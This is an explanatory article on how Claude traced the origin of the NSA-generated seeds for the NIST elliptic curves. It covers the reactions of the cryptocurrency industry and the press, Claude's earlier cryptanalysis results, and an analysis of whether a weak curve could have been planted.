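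The paper weakens the case against the NIST curves in one respect, by showing that some of their rivals had a similar problem. It also shows that rigidity is a matter of degree. One section explains how Jerry could manipulate even a rule that picks the fastest curve, and speed was among Bernstein's own reasons for designing Curve25519 as he did. This is close to Valsorda's complaint that there is no objectively best choice. But a rule with a few dozen plausible variations still gives a dishonest designer far fewer options than an unexplained 160-bit number.

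### Whether a late explanation is enough

As far as is known, Bernstein, Lange and Koblitz had not publicly responded to the October discovery by early December. The remark that Wang attributes to Menezes is about the suspected attack on 256-bit curves, not the seeds. By the criteria that Bernstein and Lange published earlier, however, the discovery does much more to resolve the suspicion about these particular seeds than to meet their demand.

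One reason is that the method still left the NSA a lot of choice. Valsorda's generous upper limit of thirty bits of freedom allows about a billion possible curves. The BADA55 team found only millions of variations for Brainpool, and considered those enough to make a standard open to manipulation. The X9.62 rules didn't require the NSA to start a generator from the clock or to stop at a particular candidate. If a designer proposed the same method today, a reviewer who wanted rigid curves would have good grounds to reject it.

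The explanation also depended on luck. Claude could trace the seeds because the program used a weak and very common generator. If Solinas had been more careful and drawn his seeds from a physical source of randomness, or rolled dice as Weis once imagined, the curves would have been just as sound, but nobody could have shown where the seeds came from. A standards body can't rely on its contributors to leave such traces, but it can require them to record how they chose their numbers and publish the record with the standard, which would have taken very little effort in 2000.

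The critics' other complaints do not depend on the seeds. In *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, Bernstein and Lange (2016) object that the standards cause unnecessary losses of simplicity, security and speed, and force programmers to trade one against another. With P-224, for example, software that fails to check incoming points can end up calculating on a related curve called the twist. Bernstein and colleagues write that if the software also reuses its key and follows one particular published method, an attacker could recover the key with about 2⁵⁸ curve additions, where a direct attack would take about 2¹¹².

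Koblitz and Menezes saw no plausible reason to mistrust the NIST curves, but they still thought it preferable to use others, for two reasons. So many people had voiced suspicions that designers might as well avoid the curves to keep everybody happy, and newer curves had technical advantages such as faster arithmetic. The October discovery removes much of the first reason. The second was always about engineering, and Koblitz and Menezes did not think that the existence of more efficient newer curves discredited the NIST curves, which were then 19 years old.

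## Reactions in the cryptocurrency industry

Most cryptocurrencies never adopted the P-curves. Bitcoin signs transactions on a different curve, secp256k1. According to Ripple's *Statement on the “Biased Nonce Sense” Paper*, Ethereum, the XRP Ledger and dozens of other systems also use it. Anthropic's discovery therefore did not directly affect these cryptocurrencies. Several well-known people in the industry still commented within a day, and discussion turned to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator. According to a popular account, Satoshi avoided P-256 out of distrust of the NSA.

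### An industry already on edge

In practice, a bitcoin belongs to anyone who can produce a valid signature for it. If a thief works out a private key and moves the coins, no bank can reverse the payment. The industry therefore follows news about ECDSA, whichever curve it concerns, and people were already nervous in October 2026.

On 7 October, nine days before Anthropic's announcement, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation urged the industry to start planning for "bunker mode". Torpey reported in *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'* (2026) that OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematical results the day before, and that Drake found it telling how few of them concerned cryptography. He thought AI might break ECDSA before quantum computers did, in the worst case within months. He defined a break as recovering a private key in, for example,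 a week on a large cluster of graphics processors. He advised big holders to move their coins to fresh addresses. A fresh address reveals only a hash of the public key until the owner first spends from it, so an attacker has no public key to work from.

Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at Coinbase, called this fear-mongering. He argued that a model can prove hard theorems without making the problems behind cryptography any easier, and that nobody had evidence of a break in elliptic curve cryptography. Adam Back, who runs the Bitcoin company Blockstream, replied "fud-burger", from the industry's abbreviation for fear, uncertainty and doubt. Lindell's objection was fair given the published evidence. However, Torpey reported in *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws* (2026) that bitcoin fell below $50,000 in December amid warnings about newly discovered weaknesses.

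People also had recent reasons to fear sabotage and bad random numbers. On 10 October Ledger, which makes devices for storing private keys, confirmed that one customer's device contained an unauthorised hardware implant, as Torpey reported in *Mt. Gox's Disgraced Ex-CEO Finds Redemption Exposing 'Spy Implants' in Ledger Devices* (2026). In July thieves had taken an estimated 1,000 bitcoin or more from users of a rival device, the COLDCARD. Bitcoin Optech (2026) attributed the thefts to a firmware bug that made the device create wallets with too little randomness.

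The word "seed" may have added to the alarm. In this industry, it usually means the secret number from which a wallet computes all its private keys, and anyone who can guess that number can take the money. In 2023 thieves emptied wallets made with the program Libbitcoin Explorer, which generated their seeds with an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. The NSA made its seeds in much the same way, but the curve seeds were never meant to be secret.

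Some coverage also did not clearly distinguish ECDSA, a signature algorithm, from the NIST curves it can use. Faridi wrote that the NIST curves underpin ECDSA, which he called the dominant way to authenticate websites, software and digital transactions. But ECDSA works on any suitable curve, and Bitcoin has never used a NIST curve.

### "Checkmate Satoshi"

The most quoted reaction came from Nicolas Bacca, a co-founder of Ledger, who posted "Checkmate Satoshi" on X. Presumably he meant that Satoshi had avoided a suspected backdoor that turned out not to exist. According to EconoTimes' *Claude AI Uncovers NSA Curve Mystery, Sparks Satoshi Debate* (2026), Bacca later said it was a joke.

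Back criticised the NSA for not disclosing a reproducible method for making its curves. That criticism still stands after the discovery, which arguably makes the agency's silence harder to excuse. With five clock readings and the name of a standard library function, outsiders would have had most of what they needed to regenerate the seeds in 2000.

Pete Kim, who leads Coinbase Wallet, suggested that fear of an NSA backdoor was a major reason Bitcoin and Ethereum use secp256k1. He thought the finding weakened that suspicion. EconoTimes paraphrased Back and Kim, so their own posts may have been more guarded or forceful than its summary. In its account, none of the three men called for any blockchain to change its curve.

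### secp256k1 and P-256 compared

Both secp256k1 and P-256 have been available to programmers since 2000. *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* gives that year for NIST's FIPS 186-2 and for SEC 2, an industry standard from a group led by Certicom. SEC 2 includes both curves and calls P-256 secp256r1. The "k" stands for Koblitz, after Neal Koblitz, and the "r" for random.

| | secp256k1 | P-256 |
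|---|---|---|
| Equation (mod *p*) | *y*² = *x*³ + 7 | *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* |
| Prime *p* | 2²⁵⁶ − 2³² − 977 | 2²⁵⁶ − 2²²⁴ + 2¹⁹² + 2⁹⁶ − 1 |
| Origin of the last coefficient | A small whole number, with no seed | A hash of the NSA's 160-bit seed |
| Extra symmetry | Yes | None known |
| Origin of the base point | Unexplained | Unexplained |

The designers of secp256k1 had far fewer curves to choose from than the designers of P-256, whose coefficient *b* could have been almost any number below *p*. The secp256k1 equation, *y*² = *x*³ + *b*, has no *x* term, and for a given prime of this kind, equations of that form describe only six essentially different curves, whatever the value of *b*. The designers could have chosen a different prime, but the one they published is very close to 2²⁵⁶ and has a form that makes arithmetic fast. This makes secp256k1 fairly rigid, though less fully documented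 than Curve25519.

The simple equation of secp256k1 gives the curve a symmetry. There is a number β, other than 1, for which β³ = 1 (mod *p*). Multiplying a point's *x*-coordinate by β leaves *x*³ unchanged, so the result is another point on the curve. Software can use this symmetry to check signatures faster, and an attacker can use it to speed up the best published general attack by a factor of about 1.7, which is negligible at this size. The larger worry is that mathematicians might one day find an attack that works only on curves with such a symmetry. The X9.62 committee had wanted random curves to guard against such discoveries. Until October, anyone comparing the two curves had to weigh that risk against P-256's unexplained seed. Now that the seed has been explained, P-256 compares somewhat better.

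secp256k1 also has a mystery of its own. Its designers never said how they chose the base point *G*, and it looks as if they followed some undisclosed recipe. Exactly one point on the curve gives *G* when added to itself. Its *x*-coordinate should be about 256 bits long, but it has only 166 bits, and the odds of that happening by chance are about one in 2⁹⁰. Halving the base point of secp224k1, a smaller curve in the same standard, gives the same *x*-coordinate. Somebody evidently started from a short number, found a point with that coordinate and doubled it. The number is only slightly longer than a SHA-1 output, so it may have begun as the hash of a forgotten text, which is what people used to believe about the NIST seeds.

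An odd base point is much less worrying than an odd coefficient. Suppose someone could easily recover private keys on secp256k1 if the base point were a special point *S*. They could then find the numbers *g* and *q* for which the standard's base point *G* equals *gS* and a victim's public key equals *qS*. The victim's private key would be *q*/*g* (mod *n*), where *n* is the number of points on the curve. This attack would work whatever base point the standard named, so a designer would gain nothing by picking a bad one.

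P-256's base point is also unexplained. It is not among the six that Anthropic traced, and Owen lists most of the base points among the open questions.

### Satoshi's reasons

Satoshi released Bitcoin in January 2009, more than four years before the Snowden leaks. Cryptographers had described the possible backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007, so a well-informed programmer might already have been wary of constants from the NSA. But the most direct evidence is Satoshi's reply to the developer Mike Hearn, who had asked about the choice of curve and later published the answer. According to the reply, Satoshi had found nothing to recommend one type of curve over another and had just picked one.

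That reply came about two years after Bitcoin's release, and Satoshi may have left something out. It is still better evidence of why Satoshi chose secp256k1 than the curve itself, which had several attractions. FXStreet's *This researcher says Bitcoin's elliptic curve could have a secret backdoor* (2020) reported that a leading cryptographer thought Satoshi chose it either for efficiency or because it might contain a secret backdoor. Others have taken the choice as a sign of caution about backdoors. The article added that the choice was unusual at the time because researchers had not yet studied the curve well.

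Claude's reconstruction can't settle whether Satoshi avoided P-256 because of its seed. It concerns what a program at the NSA did in 1997 and 1998, which Satoshi didn't know when choosing a curve a decade later. If Satoshi did distrust the seed, that was a reasonable response to a number nobody would explain, even though its origin turned out to be innocent.

Kim's account is more plausible for Ethereum, which launched in 2015, when distrust of the NSA was widespread. But Ethereum's developers could also reuse software that Bitcoin's programmers had written for secp256k1, which would have been reason enough to choose that curve.

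### Chia's doubts in March 2026

The blockchain company Chia is a clearer case of weighing the seed before choosing a curve. Chia started with BLS12-381, which lets software combine thousands of signatures and check them in one operation, and added secp256k1 and P-256 in 2023. In a post published in March 2026, seven months before the discovery, the company explained that secp256k1 had needed no deliberation because its constants were "simple and transparent" and every developer in the industry already had the software. P-256 had taken more thought, and the post said of its unexplained seed that "the concern is real."

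The author guessed that Solinas had hashed something embarrassing, such as his children's names or a ribald phrase, and never wanted to admit it. There turned out to be no such phrase, but the seed's origin is consistent with the author's broader guess that it hid no trapdoor.

Chia accepted the curve anyway, mostly for historical reasons. In the 1970s the NSA changed the lookup tables inside DES, the government's standard cipher, and outsiders suspected sabotage. Around 1990 academic researchers discovered an attack called differential cryptanalysis and realised that the changes had protected the cipher against it. The author also recalled a classified meeting in about 1996 at which the NSA advised the encryption company PGP on how to strengthen Triple DES, the cipher's successor. These episodes show that the agency sometimes made public cryptography stronger. But the NSA also pressed for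 a shorter DES key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key.

The author also argued that thousands of NSA employees and contractors would have had to keep a backdoor in P-256 secret for over 25 years, and that it would have had to stay out of Snowden's documents. This has some force, although a small group could have kept the secret from everyone else. The author's other argument was that the agency's preference for P-384 did not fit with its having a shortcut into P-256. That seems backwards, since an agency that could break P-256 would want to protect its own secrets with something else. Wang later used the same preference as evidence that the NSA did have an attack.

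### Where blockchains use P-256

Chia eventually added P-256 because Apple devices, many Android phones and most of the hardware modules in which institutions keep their keys support it. Those institutions could therefore work with Chia using equipment they already owned.

Other blockchains vary in whether they use NIST curves. The XRP Ledger accepts secp256k1 and Ed25519 keys, neither of which uses one. Neo uses P-256 for its ordinary accounts, and Tezos offers it as one of several options. Elsewhere, P-256 has mostly arrived through passkeys, which are login keys stored on a phone or computer and unlocked with a fingerprint or face scan. Passkeys commonly use ECDSA on P-256. Apple's security chip, for example, has long supported that curve but not secp256k1. *Nicolas Bacca*, a speaker profile from the Ethereum developers' conference Devcon, lists a talk by Bacca on the good and bad sides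 of passkeys.

A passkey wallet uses this login mechanism for payments. The wallet is a small program on the blockchain that stores the owner's P-256 public key. When the owner approves a payment, the phone signs a message tied to that payment, and the program releases the money only if the signature is valid. The owner never has to write down a secret phrase. Coinbase, where Kim works, launched a passkey wallet in 2024.

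Checking P-256 signatures on Ethereum used to be expensive. Ethereum charges users for every step of a computation, and it had a built-in function for secp256k1 signatures but none for P-256, so wallet programs had to do the curve arithmetic themselves. In 2023 developers proposed a built-in function for P-256, EIP-7212, which gave Ethereum's community a practical reason to care about the curve's seed. In *Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, a group of developers mentioned the proposal and asked for donations to help find the text behind the seed.

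Ethereum added a revised version of the function, EIP-7951, in its Fusaka upgrade in December 2025. The function takes a message hash, a signature and a public key, and returns 1 if the signature is valid. Ethereum had offered built-in support for P-256 for ten months when Claude traced the seed, though its ordinary accounts still used secp256k1. For people with passkey wallets, the discovery did concern the curve that protects their money. Drake's advice to keep public keys hidden would be hard for them to follow, because a passkey wallet typically stores its owner's public key on the blockchain, where anyone can read it.

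## What Security Now and the press made of it

Steve Gibson brought the discovery to a wider audience of security professionals in episode 1101 of Security Now, a weekly podcast he has presented since 2005. The episode, "ECDSA's Curves Origins", came out on 20 October 2026, four days after Anthropic's announcement. Two days later TWiT, the network that carries the podcast, published a written summary, *How AI Cracked the Mystery of ECDSA Curves* (2026). TWiT labels it as AI-generated and human-reviewed, so it probably gives Gibson's argument but may not use his wording.

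According to TWiT, Gibson thought security professionals should care about the reconstruction because they can now audit numbers they used to take on trust, and because the skill behind it could also help people test or attack cryptographic systems.

### Auditing the parameters

Before October, an outsider could confirm that the coefficient *b* followed from a published seed. With a short program, the same check can now start one step earlier, from a clock reading. Gibson is right that this is useful, because people who distrusted the seeds previously had nothing to examine except second-hand stories about what Jerry Solinas remembered.

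TWiT overstates the result, though, when it tells readers that the parameters "no longer hold secrets". Nobody has explained the base points of P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521, or why the NSA's program skipped some usable seeds. The summary mentions neither gap. It says that Claude traced base points, which could leave a reader thinking that Claude traced all of them, but among the P-curves it traced only P-192's.

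The summary also calls the NSA's methods "routine, transparent". They were routine, but the agency never published them. Another remark, that starting a basic generator from the clock would not count as secure today, applies to secret keys but not to published seeds.

TWiT's account of how Claude found the answer has the steps in the wrong order. It describes Claude running old generators from various clock readings until the output matched the seeds. According to Antipov (2026), in *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ*, a report for the Russian security site SecurityLab, Claude first noticed a pattern in the published numbers, then recovered the generator's internal state and worked back to its starting point. The order affects how convincing the dates are, because someone who tried clock readings from 1997 would end up with a date in 1997. Claude worked back from the seeds, so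 its method did not favour the dates it found.

### Why the problem suited an AI model

Gibson also gave a much broader reason for caring. According to TWiT, he said AI had solved a riddle that human experts had long failed to solve, and that this signals a new era for cryptanalysis, mathematics, science and security. In its summary, TWiT also calls for "robust AI-powered defenses". Reconstructing the seeds is weak evidence for such a large claim, because the problem was unusually well suited to a language model.

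The answer was easy to check, because a correct reconstruction reproduces the published seeds exactly. A model can therefore test each idea within moments and drop the ones that fail, without asking a person for feedback. Much security work can't be checked this way. An engineer who reviews a messaging protocol and finds no flaw can't tell whether the protocol is sound or the review missed something.

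The NSA's program also happened to use a generator that leaves traces in its output. If it had used one designed for cryptography, even a much more capable model than Claude would probably have found nothing. InternetUA's *Claude розкрив таємницю АНБ за 30 хвилин* (2026), a Ukrainian news item, reports that Claude tried 34 combinations of generators and pieces of data. Cook called the search largely brute force, but with so few combinations, little of the difficulty can have been in the computing.

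Most of the experts had instead been looking for an English sentence. In October 2023 the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever devoted an episode to the seeds, *'Jerry Solinas deserves a raise' with Steve Weis*, whose title was a guess at the missing sentence. In the episode description, the podcast looked forward to the day when somebody finds "an intelligible English string" behind the seeds. That was a reasonable expectation, since the story came from Solinas himself.

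This also answers a question in the headline of David Nield's story for the technology site TechRadar: "Is it suspicious that such an obvious thing wasn't discovered in 25 years?" It isn't very suspicious, because few people were looking for much of that time, and an apparently excellent source had told those who looked hardest to guess sentences. There is no public record of anyone testing the seeds for traces of common generators and failing. Human experts therefore spent their effort on a different task from Claude's, although TWiT's summary implies that they lost to it at the same one.

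Claude deserves some credit for avoiding the same mistake. The Anthropic employee left the sentence theory out of the prompt, but Weis's article and the bounty announcement had been online since 2023, so the theory was probably in Claude's training data. If so, Claude ignored it or gave it little weight. That is useful in a researcher, but one session isn't enough to tell how reliably Claude does it.

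Antipov also reports that Claude could not recover the starting value for B-163, one of the curves over binary fields, or explain the base points of the four larger P-curves, although these puzzles came from the same agency and the same standard and looked much like the ones Claude solved. The NSA may have made those numbers in a way that left no trace, or somebody may still find the answer.

Gibson's warning about attackers applies most directly to products that generate their secrets badly. The thieves who emptied Libbitcoin wallets in 2023 exploited the same weakness that let Claude trace the seeds. A model that recognises the output of a poor random number generator could help auditors find such products before customers lose money, but it could also help thieves find them. This skill doesn't help anyone attack a system that draws its keys from a sound source of randomness, so judging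 whether AI threatens those systems requires looking at other work.

### Claude's earlier attacks on ciphers

Better evidence had appeared in July, eleven weeks before the seed announcement. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other improves on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Anthropic wrote that neither result affected any production system. The company's Frontier Red Team published both this work and the later post about the seeds.

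Matthew Green, who had helped fund the seeds bounty, assessed the July results the next day in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026). He called the two attacks very different in quality. His notes predate the October discovery and do not discuss the seeds.

The attack on HAWK roughly halves the scheme's bits of security. If a scheme offered 128 bits, an attacker would need about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. That is still a lot of work, and the designers could restore the original strength by doubling the size of the keys. But HAWK's appeal was that it was more efficient than its rivals, so larger keys would remove most of the reason to use it. Nobody had deployed HAWK, though it was partway through evaluation for a future standard. The attack came with working code that recovered a key in a few hours from a weakened "challenge" version provided by HAWK's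 designers.

The gain against AES was much smaller. The cipher scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Claude attacked a seven-round version, while the standard version with 128-bit keys uses ten. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* gives the improvement as a factor of 200 to 800. That reduces the attacker's work by between eight and ten bits, compared with 64 in the HAWK example.

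Green was most worried that the HAWK attack only extended well-known tools that were, as he put it, "lying around", and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He thought this made the problem especially well suited to AI. When he asked Claude for its view, Claude called the result "a little embarrassing for the field".

The seed discovery fits this description closely. The random number generator was decades old and in every Unix programmer's manual, and the mathematics for recovering its state was standard. In both cases, nobody had combined the known pieces until a model did. That is a reason to expect more results of this kind wherever the necessary tools already exist and somebody can check the answer. Neither case is much evidence about problems that need a new idea.

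Reconstructing the seeds took much less effort than the July results, however. Claude did it in under half an hour. The HAWK attack took 60 hours, and each of the July results cost about $100,000, according to The Next Web. The July work also needed a lot of human encouragement. Willison (2026) highlighted some of the researchers' prompts. One researcher complained that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Others kept telling the model not to switch to a different target and to look for something worth publishing.

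In July, people had to talk the model out of a discouraging assumption about what was possible, while with the seeds, people held the unhelpful assumption. This suggests that at least some of the progress came from pairing people with a model that did not share all their assumptions. That explanation is less dramatic than a machine outthinking the experts, but it is probably more useful to anyone who wants to repeat the work.

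Gibson's claim that AI could help people attack cryptography soon had far stronger evidence behind it than the seed reconstruction. Six weeks after the episode, the NSA announced "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in ...", as quoted by Wang. Several cryptographers suspect that AI models found a practical weakness in 256-bit curves, which would be much harder than tracing a 1990s random number generator. The seed puzzle was easy, but dismissing Gibson's warning for that reason would have been a mistake.

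### Whether AI companies should look for such results

The July attacks and the December advisory also raise the question of whether AI companies should search for weaknesses at all. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who found a flaw in the NSA's Clipper encryption chip in 1994, addressed it in a short social media post on 30 November. Blaze (2026) had no affection for Anthropic, and wrote of "the rest of their cursed industry", but he thought it unfair to criticise the company for seeking disruptive discoveries. He wrote that "We can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers", and argued that cryptography improves because people find weaknesses and that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine finds them.

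Blaze does not mention the seeds or name the discovery that prompted him, but the timing suggests it may have been a quantum attack on module lattices, the mathematics behind some of the main post-quantum algorithms. Wang dates the attack to that same Monday and calls it "galactic", a word computer scientists use for a method that beats its rivals only on problems too large for anyone to run.

HAWK is a good example in Blaze's favour. The attack came while the scheme was still a proposal, so its designers and evaluators could respond before anyone depended on it. An attack on an algorithm in daily use is harder to welcome, because billions of devices may stay exposed while their makers replace it. Blaze would presumably reply that the weakness was there all along and that a hostile government might have found it first. That is a strong argument for looking for weaknesses, but it leaves open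 whom a company should tell, in what order, and how long it should wait before publishing. Blaze's post, at two short paragraphs, was too short to settle those questions.

The seeds required no such judgement. Anthropic could publish the clock readings at once, because they gave an attacker nothing to use.

### The news coverage

News sites took up the story quickly. The Chinese site DoNews had an item online by 7 a.m. Beijing time on 17 October, about six hours after Anthropic's post. Most of the headlines featured the speed of the solution. SecurityLab, InternetUA, DoNews, the Israeli site ynet and the American site Crowdfund Insider all mentioned the half-hour. That figure is weaker evidence of ability than it looks, for the reasons given above.

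The opening paragraphs varied more. ynet's *תעלומה בת 25 שנה נפתרה בחצי שעה* (2026) and Faridi's article for Crowdfund Insider both began with the suspicion that the NSA had planted a backdoor. EconoTimes began with Satoshi Nakamoto's choice of curve. SecurityLab began with the discovery and said in the same paragraph that it did not affect the security of ECDSA and that readers need not change their keys or algorithms.

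Readers of these stories mainly needed to know whether ECDSA was still safe, as far as anyone knew in October, and whether the mystery was completely solved. The table compares five accounts on both points.

| Account | Is ECDSA broken? | Parts still unexplained | Main slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipov, SecurityLab (Russia) | Says it is unaffected | Skipped seeds, B-163 and four base points | Gives the tripled prize as the original reward |
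| LINUX.ORG.RU (Russia) | Says Claude did not break it | Says some parameters remain a mystery | Dates the work to 1997 only |
| InternetUA (Ukraine) | Says there is no new threat | None mentioned | Relies on a third-hand report |
| DoNews (China) | Doesn't say | B-163 | Treats a deliberate backdoor as ruled out |
| TWiT (United States) | Reassures readers about the curves | None mentioned | Calls the NSA's methods transparent |

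The two Russian accounts are the best. A user called ant1 posted *Claude выяснил, откуда взялись параметры эллиптических кривых NIST* (2026) on the community site LINUX.ORG.RU. It is only four short paragraphs long, but it explains that Claude had neither broken ECDSA nor discovered a general way to forge signatures, and that some of the parameters remain unexplained. Its one small inaccuracy is that it links the generator only to 1997, although P-224 dates from April 1998. Even so, one of the first commenters asked whether anybody still believed in cryptography.

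Antipov gave the fullest list of open questions. He wrote that the finding makes the backdoor theory far less plausible but is not a mathematical proof that nobody sought a hidden property. He mistakenly gave the original reward as $36,864, which is the sum after tripling.

DoNews made the most serious error of the five. In *Claude 30分钟破解NIST椭圆曲线种子之谜* (2026), it reported that the result had ruled out the major doubts about a deliberate NSA backdoor, but Anthropic had claimed only that a backdoor was now much less plausible. According to a disclaimer under the item, an AI model generated the text. DoNews does mention that B-163 remains unexplained, which TWiT's human-reviewed summary leaves out.

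InternetUA got the main facts right, although it took the story from the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which had taken it from the website CyberPress. The article quotes Anthropic as saying that the work was a historical reconstruction and not a break of cryptography. This is a fair account of the company's position, but the quotation is best read as a paraphrase because it passed through several outlets and at least one translation.

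The ynet report was more careful than its headline suggested. In its analogy for the old suspicion, the Americans might have supplied the world with a sophisticated lock and kept a secret key to it. The report said that the numbers were "apparently" the output of a simple generator, and cautioned that the discovery was not absolute proof that nobody had planted a weakness. Its term for the number that starts the generator, *mispar rishoni*, could confuse a Hebrew reader, because it can be taken to mean "initial number" but is the ordinary Hebrew term for a prime number. The starting number for P-256, a clock reading, is even and therefore not prime.

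Some English-language coverage blurred the difference between explaining a number and breaking a code. TechRadar paired the seeds with a story from the newspaper Japan Today about Carter Church, an engineer who had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to break the cipher of an 1809 letter by one of Napoleon's generals. TechRadar's *'What AI mostly brings is persistence'*, another headline for the same story, said that AIs from both companies were "cracking ciphers and encryption protocols in record time", although Claude had not cracked any protocol. The summary at the top of the article was milder but also wrong. It said that Claude had been testing "elliptical curve encryption", but Claude had investigated where some published constants came from and had not tested the strength of anything.

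EconoTimes likewise wrote of "encryption standards" developed by the NSA. The standard was NIST's and covered signatures. Calling it encryption is forgivable, because web browsers also use the NIST curves to agree on encryption keys. But it is misleading to add in a headline that somebody has cracked it, because a reader would reasonably conclude that messages are no longer private.

Euronews reported in Turkish on Claude and cryptography on 1 December, but that story concerned a later result, not the seeds. The headline of *Anthropic'in Claude modeli* (2026) described a method that overcomes complex data encryption "in theory". Euronews was describing a real attack, yet its headline included a qualification that TechRadar's had lacked.

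## Does the origin of the seeds rule out a planted weakness?

Anthropic's claim that the discovery makes a backdoor much less plausible is more accurate than Cook's view that it rules one out. The clock readings sharply limit how many curves the NSA could have chosen from, but they can't show that all of those curves are strong. The limit is more reassuring if the suspected weakness would be rare.

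### Searching for a weak curve

The hash prevents a designer from choosing the coefficient directly, so the obvious way to plant a weakness is to know a secret class of weak curves and try seeds until one produces a curve in that class. Michael Scott described this danger in 1999, in a message that Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) quoted in *Verifiably random secure curves*. If one curve in a million had a flaw that only the NSA knew about, the agency could try a million seeds and publish the one that worked.

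The search would take longer than that, because most seeds fail the public tests. In the BADA55 paper, Bernstein and colleagues write δ for the share of curves that pass those tests and ε for the share that are secretly weak, so the search takes about 1/(δε) curves. The team counted the points on a million curves over P-224's prime and found that about one in 270 had a prime number of points. A one-in-a-million weakness would therefore take about 270 million curves to find, and a one-in-a-billion weakness would take about 270 billion.

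Modern hardware can manage much more than that. As a stand-in for a secret flaw, the team looked for coefficients that began with the eight hexadecimal digits BADA55EC, as about one in four billion (2³²) does. The curve and its twist also both had to have a prime number of points, a condition that about one curve in 2¹⁵ meets. A cluster of 41 graphics cards found a 256-bit example in seven hours. However, the search was easier because the team replaced SHA-1 with a hash function that suited the cards and chose a "flaw" visible in the coefficient, so the cards could discard nearly every candidate before anyone counted its points. A designer in 1997 had far slower machines, and a real weakness might take much longer to recognise.

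Until October, it was also possible that the NSA had chosen a coefficient and computed a seed to match. The agency designed SHA-1 and could have done this if it secretly knew how to reverse the function. The discovery rules this out, because a seed computed that way would look like a random 160-bit string and would have almost no chance of appearing among the first few thousand outputs of an ordinary generator started from a date in 1997.

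### The method Bernstein and Lange described

In September 2017, Bernstein and Lange told Koblitz and Menezes about a method that would need only 2⁶¹ weak curves, instead of the 2²⁰⁹ in their original argument. Koblitz and Menezes added the method to the May 2018 version of their essay.

The method doesn't require P-256 itself to belong to the weak class. Two curves over the same prime that have the same number of points are linked by isogenies, which are maps that carry the points of one curve to points of another and preserve the rule for combining them. Someone who knew a chain of isogenies from P-256 to a weak curve could carry a victim's public key along the chain and recover the private key at the other end. In outline, the NSA would have built such a link as follows:

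1. It generates a large number of curves. Half come from hashed seeds, as the standard requires, and half come from the secret weak class.
2. It looks for a hashed curve and a weak curve that have the same prime number of points. For a 256-bit prime, there are about 2¹²² prime values that this number can take. If each half contains 2⁶¹ curves with a prime number of points, there are 2⁶¹ × 2⁶¹ = 2¹²² pairs to compare, so the agency can expect about one match.
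3. It takes random steps from each of the two matching curves to others linked by isogenies, until the two paths meet.

Only about one curve in 2⁸ has a prime number of points, so the agency would have to go through about 2⁷⁰ curves. This is where the figure of 70 bits of freedom comes from.

Koblitz and Menezes still did not think the NSA had planted a weak curve. By their rough calculation, the method would take at least 2⁸⁶ bit operations, which was almost certainly too many for the agency in 1997. They also found it highly doubtful that the NSA knew of 2⁶¹ weak curves that academic researchers have yet to discover. Both arguments depend on guesses about what a secretive agency could do and what it knew.

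The clock readings provide a better reply. The method needs about 2⁶¹ acceptable curves from hashed seeds, and Valsorda estimates that the NSA's program could have produced at most about 2³⁰. Comparing 2³⁰ hashed curves with 2⁶¹ weak ones gives 2⁹¹ pairs, so the chance of a match falls to one in 2³¹, or about one in two billion. Valsorda is therefore right that the discovery rules out the method in the form Bernstein and Lange described. A larger weak class would improve the odds, but it would be harder to keep secret, and the agency would have to search even more curves.

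### Thirty bits of choice

To reach his limit, Valsorda supposes that the NSA could have started the program from any second in 1997 or 1998, and could then have published any of the first 16 acceptable seeds. Two years contain

2 × 365 × 86,400 = 63,072,000 seconds, or about 2²⁵·⁹

and multiplying by 16, which is 2⁴, gives about a billion options, or just under 30 bits. The factor of 16 allows for the usable seeds that the program passed over for no known reason. It is generous, because none of the P-curves came from later than the fourth acceptable seed in its run.

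If one acceptable curve in a trillion were secretly weak, the NSA would have had only about a one in a thousand chance of finding a weak curve for P-256, even after examining all billion options. That chance rises quickly if weak curves are more common.

| Share of acceptable curves that are weak | Curves to examine if any seed is allowed | Chance that a billion options include a weak one |
|---|---|---|
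| One in a million | 270 million | Almost certain |
| One in a billion | 270 billion | About 63% |
| One in a trillion | 270 trillion | About 0.1% |

The limit assumes that the NSA could choose the clock reading freely, which favours the sceptics. If the program read the computer's clock, the NSA could get a different starting value only by running it again at another time. The BADA55 team's software took about four seconds per curve on a single processor core in 2015. At that speed, a run as long as P-256's would take about an hour, and one machine could complete only about 7,000 runs between January and mid-November 1997. That is roughly 13 bits of choice, and computers in 1997 were much slower.

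The NSA could instead have typed in dates without waiting for them, but trying all billion options would take the same 2015 core about 35,000 years. Many machines could have shared the work, and shortcuts can speed up the counting by a factor of ten or so. If the weakness was visible in the coefficient, the agency could also have skipped most of the counting, as the BADA55 team did. An exhaustive search was possible, but in 1997 it would have been a major project, and nobody has produced evidence of one.

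The start times are slight evidence that the program read the clock. In Maryland local time, the six on Valsorda's list all fall between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m., when somebody could plausibly have been at a keyboard, but six times picked at random would all fall in that range about 9% of the time.

*Safe ECC usage*, a message to the mailing list of the engineers who maintain TLS, describes an online search for the earliest appearance of P-256's seed. Its writer half expected to find the seed in a printed table of random numbers, but found it in a draft of X9.62 whose file name carries the date 17 November 1997. A genuine clock reading for P-256 must be earlier than that, which reduces the limit to just under 29 bits. The draft also includes the seed for P-192, and the writer wondered why it omits those for P-384 and P-521. The clock readings show that the program had already produced both by then.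 The draft offered sample curves only up to 256 bits, which may be why it left them out.

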